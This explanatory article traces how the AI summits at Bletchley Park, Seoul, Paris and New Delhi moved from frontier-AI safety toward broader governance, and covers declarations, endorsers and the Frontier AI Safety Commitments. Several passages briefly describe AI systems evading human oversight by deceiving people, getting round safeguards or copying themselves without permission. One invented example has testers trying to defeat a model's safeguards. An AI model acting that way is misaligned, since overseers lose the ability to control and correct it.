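# How International AI Summit Agendas Shifted from Safety toward Broader Governance

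## What the AI summits are and who sets their agenda

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later hosts were South Korea (Seoul), France (Paris) and India (New Delhi), and Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Attendees include heads of government, ministers and executives of the companies that build the largest AI models. Each summit so far has produced a non-binding joint text, usually called a declaration, which governments endorse.

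The British government named its meeting the AI Safety Summit and devoted it to severe risks from the most advanced AI systems. Later hosts chose other names and added innovation, jobs, energy, culture and access to AI for poorer countries to the agenda. It is hard to tell whether safety was dropped, got less attention or moved elsewhere, partly because the word "safety" has had more than one meaning at these meetings. The meetings also have no fixed form, so a change of host can look like a change of mind among governments in general.

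### A series without a charter

No treaty created the summits, and they have no permanent secretariat, membership rules or standing agenda. A week before the Paris meeting, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, described them as an "improvised sequence of summits". The memo has thirty authors and draws on a workshop with people from the teams behind the earlier summits, so its account of how the summits are run is close to first-hand. Its recommendations need more caution because they assume that the series should keep its focus on the most advanced systems.

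Velasco and colleagues found only an ad hoc process for choosing the hosts of the AI summits. By contrast, the G7, a club of seven large advanced economies, rotates hosts in a set order, and countries bid to hold the UN climate conferences. In practice, a government volunteers to host an AI summit. Leaders in Seoul stated in their declaration that they would next meet in France. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told heads of state and ministers that his country was ready to host in Geneva. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), his government had settled the financing beforehand, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

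The host of each summit chooses its name and themes, draws up the guest list and drafts the declaration. According to Velasco and colleagues, heads of government have put effort into the series partly because the host can fit a summit to its own "national interests, industry needs, and political priorities." This freedom also makes the summits inconsistent from one to the next, and creates a risk that a host will put its own interests first. Velasco and colleagues also pointed out that the early hosts knew a good deal about the safety of advanced AI, and that later hosts might not.

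South Korea and Britain shared control of the agenda at the Seoul summit. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session, which was titled "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future" in the official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Safety, the subject of the earlier British summit, remained as the starting point, and innovation and inclusion were added.

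A host needs other governments to endorse its text, though, so it cannot write whatever it likes. Officials known as sherpas, the personal representatives of heads of government, do much of the bargaining before the leaders arrive. The cover note to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU member states had the Paris text on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration was widely expected on the Friday but came out late on the Saturday, with both the United States and China among the endorsers. A host has to write something that every large power can accept, or else publish a list of endorsers with some of them missing, as France did.

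The list of countries backing each summit's statement also changes. Brazil, China and Ireland were on the list for the Bletchley declaration but not for the statement that ministers adopted in Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand were added. Because the summits have no membership, a country doesn't have to resign to leave the list, and outsiders have to work out why it is missing.

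### What a declaration commits a government to

A treaty binds states in international law. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written instrument, governed by international law, in which states or international organisations with the power to make treaties intend to create legal rights and duties. An instrument can meet this definition whatever its title, and the "Joint Declaration" that Britain and China made about Hong Kong in 1984 is a binding treaty. More often, governments choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations rather than accepting obligations, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992. According to the Department of Justice Canada, states do not sign and ratify such texts as they do treaties. Journalists still write that countries "signed" the summit declarations, which is not misleading as long as "signed" means only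 "endorsed".

Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the governments behind it intend, so the wording matters. To avoid creating a legal obligation, the US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises American negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", to prefer "should" or "intend to", and to write "participants" where a treaty would use "parties". Other countries may follow different conventions, but the summit texts fit this advice closely. At Bletchley Park governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve". In Seoul they affirm an intention, or "plan to" do something. The New Delhi text opens in the name of "the participants" and uses the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" three times. The European Union was more explicit about the Paris statement. Its member states voted to endorse it by a written procedure that ended on 6 February 2025. The official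 notice, the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), recorded the approval of an "NBI", short for non-binding instrument.

A state that endorses a declaration therefore takes on no duty that another state could enforce in court, and it faces no legal penalty for ignoring the text. But according to the State Department's guidance, non-binding documents carry "significant moral or political weight". They do so because opponents and journalists can hold a government to its words, officials can cite the text when they ask for staff or money, and the next summit can build on it. The United States and Britain declined to sign the non-binding text in Paris, which they would have had little reason to do if signing had no political consequences.

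Two other kinds of document come out of the summits and are easily confused with declarations. One is the company commitment, a promise made by firms. At the Seoul summit, AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about severe risks. In their own declaration, the leaders only "note" these promises, which does not oblige any government to enforce them. In New Delhi, AI companies joined Indian developers in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which have a similar name but a very different subject. The first of these commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, is to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity.

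The other is the chair's statement or summary, which is looser still. The host publishes it in its own name as a record of what a session concluded, without needing anyone else to approve each line. The Bletchley Park summit produced one on safety testing alongside the declaration, and leaders acknowledged it in Seoul the following May. A news report that "the summit agreed" to something may be based on any of these documents, which differ a good deal in who endorsed them.

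### The four summits so far

The last column of the table names governments missing from the list of endorsers, though they may still have attended the meeting.

| Date | Host | Official name | Stated themes | Endorsers | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Risks from frontier AI, chiefly misuse and loss of control | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Russia |
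| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China, from both texts |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Public interest AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, global AI governance | 58 countries on the closing day | United States, United Kingdom |
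| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | Human capital, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, economic growth and social good | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, 91 by 24 February | Nigeria, Türkiye |

The entries for the first two summits come from the official texts, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Australian Government page that hosts the Seoul text also includes the ministers' statement. The Paris themes and the figure of 58 come from Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the figure was provisional, because the French presidency said the same day that more countries might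 still sign.

Sources give different totals for New Delhi because the number of endorsers rose within days. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the first 88 endorsers were 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it appears to date from after Bangladesh joined and before the other two did. Nigeria and Türkiye are in the last column because they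 endorsed the Bletchley declaration but are neither on the embassy's list nor among the three countries that joined later.

The rising number of endorsements is not reliable evidence of rising agreement. Each host chooses whom to invite, so a long list of endorsers may reflect a long guest list, or a text that asks little, as much as agreement. Only ten countries endorsed the Seoul leaders' text, though it was far from the most contentious of the summit texts.

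### Frontier AI, AI safety and AI governance

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming and translating. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments defined frontier AI as highly capable models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and also included specialised systems that could do comparable harm. "Today's" is usually read as moving forward as new models arrive. A literal reading would fix it at November 2023, and the definition would now cover many unremarkable models.

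At the first summit, "AI safety" meant preventing severe harm from frontier AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily correct or stop it. "AI governance" is a much broader term for all the rules, institutions and policies that steer AI, so it covers safety as well as access, jobs, energy, competition and rights.

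AI safety in the narrow sense concerns risks such as a model giving a terrorist group real help in making a biological weapon, or a system evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers in Seoul named both as severe risks. AI governance also includes subjects that are not safety problems as the Bletchley organisers understood the term. The New Delhi programme covered several of these, including countries whose researchers cannot afford the computing power to train models in their own languages, office workers who need retraining because software does half of their work, and the electricity that data centres use.

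Some subjects, such as faked video and disinformation, fall under both general AI governance and the narrower concerns of an advanced-AI summit. They trouble governments whatever system produces them, which makes them a matter of general governance. Velasco and colleagues would count them as a matter for an advanced-AI summit only to the extent that the most capable systems make the problem worse. The Bletchley text includes the problem in both categories, listing deceptive content among the general concerns, next to bias and privacy, and disinformation among the risks that frontier systems may amplify.

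The adjective "safe" is a harder case than any of these because diplomats use it for almost anything they approve of. The Paris statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists it with "human-centric" and "ethical", and India made "secure and trusted" AI one of its seven pillars. Counting such words would suggest that safety remained prominent at all four summits. A better test is whether a text addresses severe harm from the most capable models and calls for action on it.

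Governments may have done one of three things with safety at the summits. They may have dropped it, in which case severe risks should be absent from both programmes and declarations. They may have diluted it, leaving the risks in the text but in vaguer language and among many other items. Or they may have moved it, so that it left the summit agenda while work continued in government testing institutes, expert assessments, company policies or other diplomatic meetings. The declarations alone can show whether safety faded from the summits, but determining whether governments abandoned it or moved it requires evidence of what happened in those other places.

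## Bletchley Park, November 2023: an agenda confined to frontier risk

In the summer of 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, decided to call an international summit on AI safety, which left his staff only a few months to prepare. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the hurry to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the week after it ended, describing the moment as "the calm before the storm" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost OpenAI about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected OpenAI and others to release models in 2024 that had cost ten to a hundred times as much. Larger investments had so far produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a new model would be able to do, and by default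 almost anyone would be able to use it.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, also argued that companies competing to build the best models should not be the only ones testing them, and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help criminals with cyber-attacks and fraud. He said that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity might lose control of AI completely, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen.

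Rishi Sunak did not propose new laws, arguing that nobody could write sensible ones for a technology they did not yet fully understand. He promised a government institute to test models, an international statement on the risks and a panel of experts to report on the science. The summit's main results closely followed this list. He also expected leadership in safe AI to bring Britain jobs and investment, so economic interest was part of the case for a safety summit from the beginning.

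### A programme built around misuse and loss of control

The UK Government's introduction to the meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. It offered a broad one, covering physical, psychological and economic harm to anyone from an individual to a whole nation, but chose two categories of risk for the summit. The first was misuse, including biological attacks, cyber-attacks and interference with critical systems, and the second was loss of control.

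The officials left out misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation because they did not want to duplicate work already under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima Process. They also wanted a meeting of around 100 people to keep the discussion focused. About 150 came, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

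The UK Government's programme, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), was wider than this introduction suggests. The first day had four roundtables on risk. Their topics were misuse, loss of control, unpredictable leaps in what models can do, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last of these included election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Four more roundtables then considered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do about the risks, and a panel on AI in education closed the day.

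The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives short conclusions from each roundtable. The misuse group, chaired by Canada's industry minister, concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it slightly easier for less skilled attackers to carry out cyber-attacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and that the danger would grow. The group on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, noted that developers cannot take back an open model, which anyone can download, if it proves dangerous after release.

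The loss-of-control group, led by a Singaporean minister, judged the systems of the day fairly easy to control because those systems needed human prompting and generally failed to plan towards a goal over time. Its members did not think existing models posed an existential risk, and were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they found too little evidence to rule out such a threat from future models, and they raised the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development.

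The table on society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, made the strongest claim about existing systems, concluding that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Researchers from Britain's new AI Safety Institute, the testing body that Sunak had announced the week before, also presented evidence of such harms. According to Clifford, they showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when it received cues that the user was working class. The organisers thus made room for present harms in the discussion, but the summit's results were nearly all about frontier risk.

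### What governments put in the declaration

Governments had to agree on what frontier AI was before they could agree on its risks, and Clifford told MPs that the definition had been contentious. Four AI companies had launched an industry body in July and defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. The British government's definition said "match or exceed" instead, and the summit kept this wording. This met part of Strait's objection by including the best models already on sale, but it still excluded simpler software that can harm people, such as a program that unfairly rejects loan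 applications.

Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

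The declaration is more restrained than Sunak's speech, which quoted a warning by hundreds of AI experts about "the risk of extinction from AI". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which covers both a chatbot that misreads an instruction and a system that escapes its operators.

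Governments agreed on two lines of work. The first was to identify the safety risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks that kept up with the technology. The second was for each country to develop policies to match the risks, including more transparency from developers, ways to measure what models can do, tools for safety testing, and expertise inside government. The second is weaker because the policies were to be "respective", countries would collaborate only "as appropriate", and their approaches could differ with national circumstances. A government could plausibly satisfy it by continuing its existing plans.

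The first line of work led the countries at the summit to agree the next day to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Sunak had proposed a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio's group to summarising existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models and identifying gaps in it, without making policy recommendations. Participating countries would nominate experts to advise the group, and Clifford said the countries had been asked to avoid people with large commercial interests. Mexico is on the list of countries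 supporting the report but not on the list for the declaration.

When MPs asked whether such a report would be out of date by the time so many countries had approved it, Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would come after six months instead of twelve. He hoped Bengio would finish the report just before the next generation of models arrived.

The declaration also covered subjects beyond frontier AI. Before turning to frontier risk, governments listed human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that needed attention, and called all of these issues "critically important". Further on, they supported helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and asked each other to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The first declaration therefore included most of the subjects that later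 hosts made central to their programmes. But the two lines of work dealt only with frontier risk. For everything else, governments pointed to existing forums and promised to keep talking.

### The argument over China

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. Two days before the summit, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reported that Britain's decision to invite China had been controversial. Some of the criticism came from Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him asking him to withdraw the invitation. The trade-press article *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quoted her argument that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She cited Britain's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from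 its 5G networks. According to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she also wrote that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at the summit.

Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious unless it at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. After China endorsed the text, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that those who had opposed the invitation and those who had thought agreement impossible "were wrong". China's endorsement was stronger evidence that agreement was possible than that the invitation was right. Truss's doubt about compliance would have been a serious objection to a treaty, but the declaration contained very little that China or anyone else could break.

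Clifford had gone to Beijing before the summit and found the Chinese more willing than he expected. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, he recalled that researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI sorted the risks much as Western safety researchers did, with categories that included systems that copy and improve themselves, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He also thought the timing had been lucky, because in late 2023 China felt far behind and American chip export controls seemed to be working. Within months, Chinese confidence had recovered, and he was unsure whether even such a modest text would still have been possible. This is a guess, and he admitted that it might be too pessimistic, but it is a reason not to read China's endorsement as a settled position.

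### The separate agreement on testing

On the second day the organisers split the governments into two groups. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, chaired a session for ministers from all the countries, including China. That session produced the agreement on Bengio's report. Sunak chaired a smaller meeting on testing AI models before their release. The European Union attended, along with ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

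Clifford told MPs that China had not refused to join. The organisers had planned from early on to limit this session to "like-minded" governments, because the testing would be intrusive and touch on national security. He also pointed out that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. He hoped testing standards might converge over time, but thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime.

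Commercial pressure was part of the case for involving governments. Clifford thought OpenAI had acted responsibly by testing GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. But the company had no serious competitor in chatbots at the time, and he expected very strong commercial pressure to release the next version early. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks that some tests require.

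Sunak announced that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The document behind the announcement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more tentative. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing and to share results with countries where a model would be used. The document contains no procedure for a model that fails its tests and gives no government the power to block a release. The companies did not hand over their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have allowed the most thorough examination. Clifford thought that testers needed only the kind of access that the public would have. He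 acknowledged that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

An early assessment, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, found both the declaration and the testing agreement "relatively thin on detail". That is fair, but the testing agreement, unlike the declaration, would have government staff to carry it out. Britain and the United States had each just announced an AI safety institute, and Britain had committed £100 million to its own over two financial years.

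### The dispute over a narrow agenda

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists among the signatories Amnesty International and the British and American trade union federations, the TUC and AFL-CIO. They thought the agenda was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks, when people were already being fired by algorithms or living under biometric surveillance. They also objected that workers and the communities most affected had hardly any say, while the companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems.

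On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris also argued, in a speech at the American embassy in London, that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She accepted that AI-enabled cyber-attacks and biological weapons were profound threats that demanded global action. But she said that other harms also feel existential to the people who suffer them, and gave three examples: a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition.

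Harris was stretching the word "existential", since a disaster for one family is not a threat to humanity, but her point about safety holds without it. Britain's own introduction had defined safety broadly enough to include all her examples, so the decision to concentrate on misuse and loss of control reflected priorities rather than the definition. She was not rejecting the British project. She announced the American safety institute in the same speech and took part in the summit the next day.

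The question of poorer countries had already come up at Bletchley Park. Clifford told MPs there was a division between "AI takers and AI makers". Only a few companies, based in the United States, London and China, could afford to train the largest models, but everyone would live with the consequences. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The programme offered aid but did not settle what role African governments would have in decisions about frontier models.

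The organisers defended their agenda by repeating that other bodies were dealing with the wider harms. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a later paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, likewise described Bletchley as a complement to work at the UN, the OECD and the G20. Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, told MPs that critics had "massively oversold" the opposition between present and future risks. He said that civil-society groups with both kinds of concern had attended and that the companies also worked on bias. The government had also held discussions before the summit with the Royal Society, the British Academy and others. These defences do not settle the unions' complaint about the guest list, because a meeting on a narrow subject can still give a proper hearing to the people it affects.

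Another defence of the narrow agenda is that it made agreement possible. Clifford came close to saying this when he told MPs that the organisers had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level" to find common ground with China. He also told ChinaTalk that they had always expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin". But this is an argument for asking little of governments, which is different from limiting the subject. Governments endorsed a long list of wider concerns in the same text, apparently without preventing agreement. Agreeing on what to do about those concerns would have been much harder. Clifford counted whether bias and unequal economic effects are safety issues among the hardest questions the summit had left open. The narrow focus probably helped governments settle on a programme of work within two days, although they could all endorse the text because it was vague.

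Participants also put off most of the harder questions about frontier AI. According to the chair's summary, some suggested turning companies' voluntary promises into law, or presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. Others wanted governments to test models during training. Participants agreed to return to such ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France. When an MP asked Clifford whether those meetings would also concentrate on safety, he said the hosts would decide, although both had accepted on the understanding that they were taking on "the AI safety summit".

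## Seoul, May 2024: innovation and inclusivity join safety

The second summit was smaller than the first. On 21 May 2024 leaders met for one session by video link, and the next day ministers met in person in Seoul. The South Korean government held a conference called the AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' meeting, in the same place and with mostly the same participants, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

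President Yoon Suk Yeol told the other leaders that he wanted to "expand the scope of our discussion to include AI innovation and inclusivity". In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he argued that innovation would give the world economy a new source of growth and help with problems such as climate change. He used "inclusivity" to mean that people should benefit from AI wherever they lived and however much they earned. The dangers he mentioned were a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, which had been central to the British programme.

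Yoon's wider agenda predated the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. In September 2023 his government announced a "Digital Bill of Rights" in which safety was one of five principles, alongside freedom, fairness, innovation and solidarity. But he also welcomed the British and American safety institutes and promised a South Korean one.

The organisers left other governments little time to bargain over the wording. The EU normally approves a non-binding instrument in two steps, but this time it merged them because the organisers had told it late which documents there would be to sign. This explanation comes from the Hungarian version of a note to member states, the Council of the EU's *Tájékoztató a Tanács számára és jóváhagyás kérése* (2024). Member states discussed drafts on 8 May and received final versions on 13 May. Their ministers were due to approve the texts on 21 May, the day the leaders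 met.

### Three texts from governments

Governments endorsed three documents in Seoul, and companies endorsed two more.

| Document | Date | Who endorsed it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked aims |
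| Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the declaration | 21 May | The same ten countries and the EU | Cooperation between AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | The same ten and the EU, with Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates | The three aims in more detail, with a plan for severe-risk thresholds |
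| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies at first | Managing severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and others | Safe and sustainable AI that benefits people equally |

The ten countries whose leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration are the same ten that had attended Sunak's closed session on testing at Bletchley Park. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They supported new safety institutes and acknowledged that developers of frontier AI have a particular responsibility, but they named no specific danger. The text, as reproduced by the Australian Government, does not mention weapons or loss of control, or use the word "catastrophic", which appeared in the Bletchley Declaration. Much of it concerns gaps in access to AI between and within countries,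 cultural and gender diversity, human creativity, and the technology's environmental impact.

The annex is narrower. Leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety, and listed steps that this "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together. None of these is a firm promise, but governments were setting up bodies that could carry them out. Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced safety institutes, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that on the first day of the summit, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, published a strategy for the American institute and announced plans to bring the network together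 in San Francisco later in the year. The annex also describes safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", whereas at Bletchley Park governments had mostly presented it as protection against harm.

Of the government texts from Seoul, the Ministerial Statement had the most endorsers, 27 countries and the EU, and described the dangers in the most detail. It identified two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. The first was a model's ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second was its ability or tendency to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. This second description is more specific than the Bletchley wording on loss of control, and a laboratory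 can at least try to measure whether a model deceives its testers or copies itself to another computer.

Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe without suitable safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to that point. They suggested judging a model by its capabilities, its safeguards, its likely misuses and the number of people it would reach. They also accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of dangerous models developed in their own countries.

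The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The statement itself is more cautious, saying that ministers "plan to collaborate" and have the "ambition" of developing proposals "for consideration" before the Paris summit. No government promised to adopt a threshold or to stop a company from releasing a model that crossed one. Still, governments had previously agreed only that catastrophe was possible, and they were now planning a common way to measure the danger.

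### What the first 16 companies promised

The companies went further than the governments. Nine of the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The 16 included all nine companies from the Bletchley testing session, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted the newcomers from China and the Gulf. Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, also signed in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

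Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would recognise severe risks in its models and what it would do about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had such frameworks. IBM also signed, but according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it has summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.

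The central idea is the severe-risk threshold, the point at which a company would consider a model's risk intolerable without adequate precautions. The company must set the threshold in advance, explain its choice and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It can define the threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of the risk, or by other factors such as where people will use the model. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as kept by the policy archive AGORA, also says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold. A promise never to release anything "dangerous" would not meet this requirement, because nobody could check it.

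Once a company has set its thresholds, it has to assess each frontier model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should monitor how close the model is to a threshold and prepare its safeguards. If the model reaches a threshold, the company may continue to develop or release it only if it judges that those safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can do this, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

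The remaining promises concern accountability. Companies must give staff the responsibility and resources to apply the framework, report publicly on how they are applying it, and explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in checking it. They can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They can change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons.

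The signatories "undertake" to follow the Commitments. This is a stronger verb than governments used about themselves, but the same sentence calls the Commitments voluntary. The Commitments also drop the ambiguous word "today's" from the Bletchley definition of frontier AI.

### How a threshold would work: a biological example

Biological weapons are a useful example because companies and governments both treat them as a severe risk. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that four AI companies launched in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that models may lower the barriers to creating both known and new biological threats, and acknowledges that thresholds for this risk can be difficult to set and test. The figures below are invented.

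Suppose a company decides that a model would be intolerable if it gave people with no training in biology substantial help towards making a dangerous virus. To measure "substantial help" before releasing a new model, the company recruits 100 such people and gives them a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model with its safeguards switched off. The company has decided beforehand that the model crosses the threshold if the second group completes at least twice as many steps correctly. The first group completes 20 per cent of the steps correctly and the second 50 per cent, so the company can't release the model as it stands.

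Next the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers, and better protects its weights against theft. Then it repeats the trial with these safeguards on and asks outside experts to try to get round them. If the volunteers with the model now do no better than those without it, and the experts can't get round the safeguards, the company can reasonably judge that the remaining risk is below its threshold and release the model. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, but users can no longer easily get at it. If the experts quickly defeat the filter, the company has to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. If it can't protect the weights from theft, even keeping the model in-house may be too risky, which is why the promise covers development as well as release.

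A company that publishes its weights would have fewer options after the same test result, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter and may be able to train away its refusals. This affects some of the signatories. When Najwa Aaraj, the head of the Technology Innovation Institute, endorsed the Commitments, she also said the institute was committed to making its language models open source. It can do both only as long as its models stay well short of dangerous capabilities.

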